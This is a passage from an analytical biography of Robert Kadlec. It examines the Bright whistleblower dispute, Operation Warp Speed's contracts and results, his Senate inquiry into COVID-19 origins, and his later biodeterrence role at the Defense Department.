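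Bright, BARDA's director, alleged that Kadlec could have acted much sooner. The Intercept (2020) wrote that Bright's whistleblower complaint partly explained why the country had run out of masks for health workers, and that it made Kadlec a "new villain" of the response. Bright's main example was an offer from Mike Bowen, whose company, Prestige Ameritech, made masks in Texas. On January 22, Bowen told HHS that he could restart four idle production lines and make about 1.7 million N95s a week. HHS did not accept the offer.

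Accepting the offer would not have prevented the shortage, because at that rate the lines would have made about 88 million masks in a year, or 2.5 percent of what HHS thought the country needed. But they would have doubled the stockpile's supply in about five months. ASPR's best excuse is that it had no emergency appropriation until March 6, and a large order in January would have taken money from other products. But restarting four lines would have been a much smaller commitment than that, and Kadlec already knew that a shortage was likely.

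### The removal of Rick Bright

On April 20, 2020, HHS transferred Bright to the National Institutes of Health. According to Michigan Public (2020), he said this was because he had resisted promoting drugs such as hydroxychloroquine, a malaria treatment that Trump had praised. On May 5 he filed his complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. The complaint named Kadlec, his direct superior, and included both the retaliation charge and the allegations about masks and contracts.

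HHS told NPR (2020) that it "strongly disagrees" with the complaint, and Trump called Bright "a disgruntled employee". The department pointed out that Bright had asked the FDA to authorize hydroxychloroquine for emergency use, and the FDA did so on March 28. Bright answered that he had sought a narrower authorization, for hospital patients, as a compromise with superiors who wanted to make the drug much more widely available. The FDA withdrew the authorization in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. So Bright was right to be cautious about the drug, but that doesn't establish why HHS moved him.

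The two sides also described Bright's new job differently. Jordan (2020), a Republican congressman from Ohio, wrote in a letter to the Special Counsel that HHS had chosen Bright to lead a new program for developing COVID-19 tests, and that he had taken paid leave instead of starting work. Bright called the job "less impactful". The Special Counsel's office later described it as non-supervisory, which supports his description.

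On May 8, Bright's lawyers said the office had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the transfer was retaliatory and would ask HHS to suspend it for 45 days while the office investigated. The office would not confirm this. The Intercept's (2020) report of the finding also relied on the lawyers. Even if the lawyers described the finding accurately, it was only a preliminary judgment that justified further investigation.

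Bright never got his old job back, and he left the government in October 2020. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021) reported in August that he and HHS had settled, but it contained no ruling on whether HHS had retaliated. Kadlec had left office by then and the Biden administration was running the department, so the decision to settle is weak evidence of who was right.

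### The origin of Warp Speed

Eight days before Bright's transfer, Kadlec and Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center that regulates vaccines, sent Azar a proposal called "Project Warp Speed". They wanted a vaccine for every American who needed one, with "broad access to the public by October 2020". They modeled the project on the Manhattan Project because it had put many separate efforts under one authority, which HHS had lacked in both the exercise and the evacuations. Azar and Kadlec brought in the Defense Department, and Kadlec changed "Project" to "Operation" to reflect the department's role.

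Within three weeks, Armstrong and Jacobs (2020) reported the plan in *Trump's 'Operation Warp Speed' Aims to Rush Coronavirus Vaccine*. The goal was 300 million doses by the end of the year, with taxpayers bearing much of the cost of failed candidates. When the administration announced the program on May 15, the goal was still 300 million doses, but only the first were due by January 2021, and the October deadline had been dropped after about a month.

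Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, became chief adviser, and Army General Gustave Perna took charge of operations. Marks soon went back to regulating vaccines at the FDA.

### How the program worked

Slaoui's team spread the risk by choosing six vaccine candidates, two from each of three technologies. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), officials wanted candidates that could enter large trials between July and November 2020, and companies that could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. All six vaccines train the immune system to recognize the spike protein on the surface of the coronavirus. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making the protein, viral-vector vaccines use a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, and protein vaccines contain the protein itself. Only the protein technology had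 been used in licensed vaccines, but the other two were expected to be faster to adapt and produce.

Vaccine trials normally proceed in sequence, from a small safety test to a study with thousands of volunteers. Companies told GAO that they do this partly because the later stages cost the most, and they want to know that a vaccine is promising before paying for them. Under Warp Speed, companies combined or overlapped stages and ran some animal studies alongside human trials. All six companies still ran early safety tests, collecting initial data on safety and antibodies before starting large human studies. The FDA based its first two authorizations on trials that showed about 95 percent efficacy and followed volunteers for about two months after vaccination.

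Companies also began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be worthless, so the government took on much of this risk by ordering in advance. The table shows the first production order from each company, each for 100 million doses, using figures from GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

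| Company | Type | First order | When the government paid | Status in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorization | Authorized December 11 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | Authorized December 18 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | Authorized February 27 |
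| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | At milestones | In large trials |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | In large trials |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | In mid-stage trials |

These contracts closely follow the ideas Kadlec defended in 2013. Pfizer's resembles the original BioShield model, and the other five add the milestone payments allowed by the 2006 act. Moderna had never brought a product to market, and officials told GAO that interim payments helped its cash flow. VaxGen received no interim payments under its BioShield contract for an anthrax vaccine.

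The Defense Department signed the production contracts on behalf of HHS. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansion, and the military agreed to lend 16 quality-control staff to two plants. By December 2020, officials had used the Defense Production Act, which had puzzled participants in Crimson Contagion, to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders.

### Results and credit

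Health workers gave the first shots on December 14, 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. No earlier vaccine had been developed as quickly. The program met its target for first doses but missed its target for volume. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, and 226 million by March 29. Officials then expected to have enough for all adults by the end of May, about seven months after the deadline that Kadlec and Marks had proposed.

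Distribution was a weaker part of the effort. GAO recommended in September 2020 that HHS set a timetable for a national distribution plan, but states often did not know how many doses they would get or when. By March 27, 2021, the government had delivered 180.6 million doses and health workers had given 147.8 million of them.

The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. Kadlec's figure for Warp Speed is $26 billion, perhaps because he includes treatments as well as vaccines. As the strategy had assumed, some of the money went to candidates that Americans never used. The losses at Emergent's Baltimore plant came from contamination, not from a flaw in the vaccines themselves.

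Kadlec told senators in 2025 that he "co-conceived" Warp Speed, and the April proposal supports that. His claim covers only the idea for the program. Slaoui's team chose the portfolio, and Perna ran the logistics. In answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2020), Perna credited Azar and the defense secretary, Mark Esper, with having "set conditions for success". Bright also deserves some credit, because he ran BARDA for most of March and April 2020, when HHS funded vaccine development at Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi before the program existed.

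Vaccine research was also well under way before Kadlec and Marks wrote their proposal. The first American trial of a COVID-19 vaccine had begun in March. In 2013, the Defense Department's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million for mRNA work, and government scientists later contributed to the company's COVID-19 vaccine. Janssen had already used its viral vector in an Ebola vaccine.

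Pfizer's vaccine is the best test of how much Warp Speed contributed. The company took no federal money for development and did not let officials observe production in its plants, yet it won authorization a week before Moderna. A first vaccine would therefore probably have arrived at about the same time without the program, although the promise of a $1.95 billion order must have made Pfizer's investment less risky. Warp Speed probably made more difference to the number of doses and to the second vaccine, Moderna's. Moderna received $430 million for development in April 2020 and a production contract in August. By April 2021 the government had ordered 300 million doses from it, as many as from Pfizer.

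## The COVID-19 origins inquiry and Kadlec's views on biological threats since 2021

Kadlec left HHS in January 2021 and returned to the Senate health committee, where Richard Burr was now the senior Republican. He spent 18 months there, with a staff of eight, investigating the origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. One hypothesis was that an infected animal had passed it to people, probably through the live-animal trade. The other was a research-related incident, meaning an infection during laboratory work or fieldwork on a pathogen, whether or not anyone had altered it. In 2025, Kadlec told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "a preponderance of evidence" supported a research-related incident.

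### Who endorsed the inquiry

The inquiry's published findings came from Republicans, and no Democratic senator put their name to them, though Kadlec calls the inquiry bipartisan. In a foreword to the Senate HELP Committee minority oversight staff's *An Analysis of the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Burr wrote that he and Patty Murray, the committee's Democratic chair, had announced a joint effort in 2021 and were still working on it. The report was an interim product of the Republican staff alone. ProPublica's *A Secret Language of Chinese Officialdom* described a nine-person team that Burr had commissioned. In April 2023 Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, released a fuller text, *Muddy Waters*, which Kadlec and Foster (2023) wrote with the committee's Republican staff.

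Kadlec's 2025 summary to senators was slightly firmer than the documents it described. The 2022 report called a research-related incident the most likely origin but said this was not "dispositive". In 2023, Kadlec and Foster called both hypotheses plausible and wrote that the preponderance of *circumstantial* evidence favored an unintentional incident. Kadlec left out the word "circumstantial" in his summary.

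### The case for a research-related incident

Much of the argument concerns investigators' failure to find the evidence they would expect from an animal origin. After SARS appeared in 2002, scientists identified infected animals within six months, and that virus had jumped to people at least five times in different markets. Chinese scientists reported that all 457 animal samples they tested from the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan were negative for SARS-CoV-2. They found the virus in 73 of 923 samples from surfaces and other parts of the market, but its genetic sequence was nearly identical to that of the virus in human patients, so infected shoppers or vendors could have left it there.

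The lack of a reported infected animal is weaker evidence than it seems. Kadlec and Foster acknowledge that local authorities closed the market, removed the live animals and disinfected the site, which may have destroyed the evidence. They also describe China's data as incomplete and contradictory. If Chinese officials withheld information about the market, their failure to report an infected animal doesn't show that there wasn't one.

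The positive case for a laboratory origin centers on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, China's leading center for coronavirus research. Before the pandemic, its scientists had collected more than 15,000 samples from bats, many in southern China and Southeast Asia, where the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live. They also made chimeric viruses, joining the spike protein of one coronavirus to the body of another to see whether the result could infect human cells. They did some of this work at biosafety level 2, a moderate standard of containment. The Senate HELP Committee minority oversight staff pointed out that SARS had escaped from laboratories at least six times before, in China, Taiwan and Singapore.

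A 2018 grant proposal is probably the most suggestive item. EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group, asked the Defense Department's research agency to fund work with the Wuhan institute that included inserting furin cleavage sites into SARS-related viruses. An enzyme in human cells can cut the spike protein at such a site, which helps the virus enter the cell. SARS-CoV-2 has a furin cleavage site, and no other known virus in its immediate group does. The agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the institute did the work anyway. Furin cleavage sites also occur naturally in other viruses.

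The laboratory case has a larger gap, which is the lack of a known precursor to SARS-CoV-2. The closest relative the institute is known to have held, RaTG13, shares 96.3 percent of its genome with SARS-CoV-2. The roughly 1,100 differences, in a genome of about 29,900 letters, are far too many for RaTG13 to be the direct source. Kadlec and Foster list this gap first among the points against their own hypothesis. They note that the institute had about 100 unpublished sequences from related viruses and that it took its database offline in September 2019. A closer ancestor could have been among those sequences, but this is only a possibility.

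The inquiry also collected patents, purchase records and official statements that suggested safety problems in 2019. On November 19, for example, the institute sought an air incinerator to sterilize exhaust from an autoclave, and a visiting official that day relayed instructions from Beijing about a "complex and grave situation" in safety work. These records are hard to interpret because high-containment laboratories regularly buy and patent safety equipment, and none of the documents describes a coronavirus infection. Some of the interpretation depended on Toy Reid, a team member who told ProPublica that Chinese officials discuss embarrassing matters in innuendo. After ProPublica's article appeared, other Chinese speakers disputed some of his translations.

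The 2023 text also proposed a specific kind of accident, a containment failure during vaccine research. Zhou Yusen, a Chinese military scientist who had worked with the Wuhan institute, applied for a COVID-19 vaccine patent on February 24, 2020. The application included results from mice, and experts whom the team consulted thought he must have started by November 2019, before the known outbreak. This would be very strong evidence if the estimate were reliable. But Zhou had 44 days after China published the virus's sequence on January 11, and other developers also moved extremely fast that winter, with American volunteers receiving a first experimental vaccine in March. The same experts concluded that a second military team, in Harbin, must have started by early December, and Kadlec and Foster found nothing connecting that team to the outbreak in Wuhan. So either two teams had early access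 to the virus or its sequence, or the experts overestimated how long the work takes.

The 2022 report said that the institute's chimeric viruses caused severe illness in mice with human cell receptors. The 2023 version corrected this to say that the limited published results showed low pathogenicity, which makes the experiments appear less dangerous.

### The market and the official assessments

About a third of the earliest known patients had a link to the Huanan market, which sold live raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch the virus. The Republican staff argued that this figure may be misleading because China's first case definition required a link to the market, so doctors would have missed patients without one. Michael Worobey and colleagues addressed part of that problem in *Science* in 2022 by mapping where patients lived. Even those with no known connection to the market tended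 to live near it, and positive samples inside the market clustered in the area where vendors sold live mammals. Some of the clustering of patients' homes could have arisen because doctors were looking for cases near the market, but this is a less convincing explanation for where the positive samples were found.

In a companion paper, Jonathan Pekar and colleagues argued that two early lineages of the virus probably came from separate jumps into people. Separate jumps would be hard to reconcile with a single laboratory infection. The Republican staff interpreted the same low genetic diversity as a sign of one successful jump, though they did not rule out two.

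Later genetic analysis found raccoon dog material at some of the stalls where swabs had tested positive for the virus. This confirms that a plausible host was there, but not that it was infected. Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, found in 2023 that samples with more raccoon dog material did not tend to contain more virus.

The market hypothesis seems better supported by the published evidence, because it explains where the early cases and the positive samples were. The laboratory hypothesis could explain why a bat virus from more than 1,000 miles away appeared in Wuhan, although the wildlife trade could also have brought it there. Kadlec's inquiry made a reasonable case for investigating the institute, but it did not show that the institute had the virus, so "preponderance" is too strong a word.

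Official assessments remain divided. In a declassified summary from June 2023, four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored, with low confidence, natural exposure to an infected animal. The Energy Department favored a laboratory origin with low confidence, and the FBI with moderate confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also favored a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on new pathogens said that the available evidence pointed toward an animal origin, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the records it requested.

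### From an accident to weapons research

Kadlec's later publications shifted in focus from a laboratory accident to a possible military program. The Scowcroft Institute, a research center at Texas A&M University, republished the first installment as *Muddy Waters* (2024), with an introduction that raises the question of whether research in Wuhan could have been part of a biological weapons program. In July 2025 it published a sequel under Kadlec's name alone, *A Critical Review of COVID-19 Origins* (2025), with a notice that the views were his and not necessarily the university's. The institute's *Responses to A Critical Review of COVID 19 Origins* (2025) includes a Politico report that the paper, by a Defense Department nominee, suggested COVID-19 may have been part of Chinese military weapons research.

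This claim goes much further than a laboratory accident, and the evidence in the 2023 text gives it little support. The text describes an unintentional incident during vaccine work. Military scientists develop vaccines to protect troops from ordinary disease as well as from biological weapons. The Pentagon's research agency, for example, funded Moderna's mRNA work in 2013, which is not proof of an American weapons program. American intelligence agencies disagree about the virus's origin, but in 2023 all of them judged that China had not developed it as a weapon. That judgment is compatible with an accident in a laboratory with military connections, but not with the escape of a virus from weapons development.

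### Oversight of risky research and DNA orders

Kadlec's former office had some responsibility for preventing accidents of this kind in research that HHS paid for. In December 2017, four months after he became assistant secretary, HHS adopted a framework for reviewing proposed research that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. It replaced a three-year pause on funding for some experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Under the framework, a funding agency such as the NIH decided whether a proposal might qualify and, if so, referred it to a department-wide group, run by ASPR, that weighed the risks against the benefits.

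The weak point of the review process was that ASPR could review only the projects that funding agencies referred to it, and they referred just a handful in the first five years. The NIH had supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan institute through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, but its officials decided that the work did not meet the definition, so ASPR's group never reviewed it. Kadlec was responsible for the office that ran the reviews, but he did not necessarily judge individual projects himself.

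ASPR also managed federal guidance for companies that make DNA to order. The voluntary guidance, issued in 2010, asked companies to check their customers and compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. In August 2020, ASPR asked the public how to update it, since companies could by then make more kinds of genetic material than it covered. The subject fits Kadlec's 2014 warning to Congress that someone might soon be able to design and build a new pathogen. But HHS did not issue the revised guidance until October 2023, after he had left. In both cases, his personal influence is much less clear than his office's role.

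### Deterring biological attack

In 2025 President Trump nominated Kadlec to be the first assistant secretary of defense for nuclear deterrence, chemical, and biological defense policy and programs. The administration calls the department the War Department and his title assistant secretary of war. Congress created the post mainly to put one official in charge of managing nuclear weapons. Its holder also oversees the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction.

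At his hearing on November 4, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Conduct a Confirmation Hearing on the Nominations* (2025), Kadlec listed four priorities. Three concerned nuclear forces, and the fourth was to "deploy credible capabilities to deter adversary biological weapons use". Almost all of the senators' questions to him were about nuclear weapons. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said that biological warfare had been underestimated and then moved on to nuclear testing.

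Kadlec now focuses on threats from states. He told senators that the country faced two nuclear peers, evidently China and Russia, and a risk of simultaneous wars with adversaries that each had advanced weapons, including "chem-bio" ones. He was more careful in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he said that the United States had publicly found "multiple countries" in violation of the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, but did not name them. The State Department has been more specific. It has reported that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs, but has made a less definite charge against China, that its research raises concerns about compliance. Kadlec's remark about adversaries is therefore better supported for Russia and North Korea than for China.

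Non-state actors, a main concern of the 2004 directive he co-wrote, are less prominent in these answers. Kadlec addressed them mostly through his claim that scientific advances are "lowering or eliminating barriers" for anyone who wants advanced chemical or biological weapons. He also said that artificial intelligence and high-performance computing complicate the threat, but he didn't explain how. "Lowering" is easier to defend than "eliminating", because better design tools and cheaper DNA can replace some expertise but not the practical skills and organization that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasized.

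Deterrence is a priority for Kadlec, although in the 1990s he doubted that threats to retaliate would prevent an attack that looked natural. The dispute over COVID-19's origins supports that doubt. If intelligence agencies cannot agree on whether a pandemic began in a market or a laboratory, they might also struggle to identify an attacker quickly enough for a president to respond.

The written answers suggest a partial way around this. Kadlec wanted the military's chemical and biological defense program to deliver protective equipment and other defenses faster, so that troops could keep fighting after an attack. An enemy who expects to gain little has less reason to attack, even if nobody can prove who was responsible. This kind of deterrence is more plausible for soldiers, whom the military can train, equip and vaccinate, than for civilians. Kadlec noted that the program was not responsible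 for natural pandemics, which he left mainly to HHS and other parts of the Pentagon. That follows the program's legal mandate, but it also means he now has less direct control over civilian preparedness than he had at HHS.

He took office on December 29, 2025. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) says that he gave the keynote address on March 12 at the launch of a report on deterring biological weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the National Defense University hosted the event, and more than 100 senior leaders attended. Five days later he returned to nuclear forces, telling a House subcommittee that American strategy was at "a critical inflection point", according to the War Department's *Department Leader Says Nuclear Triad Must Be Upgraded to Meet Dual Threat*. The keynote shows that he has kept biological weapons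 on the agenda, but a better test will be whether the department pays for the detection, vaccines and protective equipment that his approach requires.

### Are the threats exaggerated?

The defense analysts Al Mauroni and April Arnold argue that worst-case scenarios distort biodefense policy. A planner who starts with the most damaging attack imaginable can justify almost any program, since even a tiny probability multiplied by catastrophic losses gives a large expected loss. Such scenarios leave out how many steps an attacker must complete and whether any government or group wants to try. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts to spread anthrax caused no known deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

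Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is likewise about weapons programs in general. Criticism of Kadlec by name mostly concerns the stockpile, and the general argument could be correct even if that criticism is unfair.

The best reply to the critics is the example of the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest such program in history. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A lack of visible attacks is therefore poor evidence that states lack the weapons. It is better evidence that terrorists lack them, because they are less able to hide a large program and have less reason to hold a working weapon in reserve. In this respect, Kadlec's recent emphasis on states improves on the warnings of the early 2000s.

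COVID-19 offers a second reply. It had killed more than 1.1 million Americans by April 2023, and a country that prepared only for likely events would have been no better protected against it. But this reply mainly supports spending on measures that also help against natural disease, such as masks, hospital capacity and rapid testing. Mauroni and Arnold's objection is strongest when applied to a vaccine against a single weapons agent, because the vaccine's value depends on predicting an enemy's plans.
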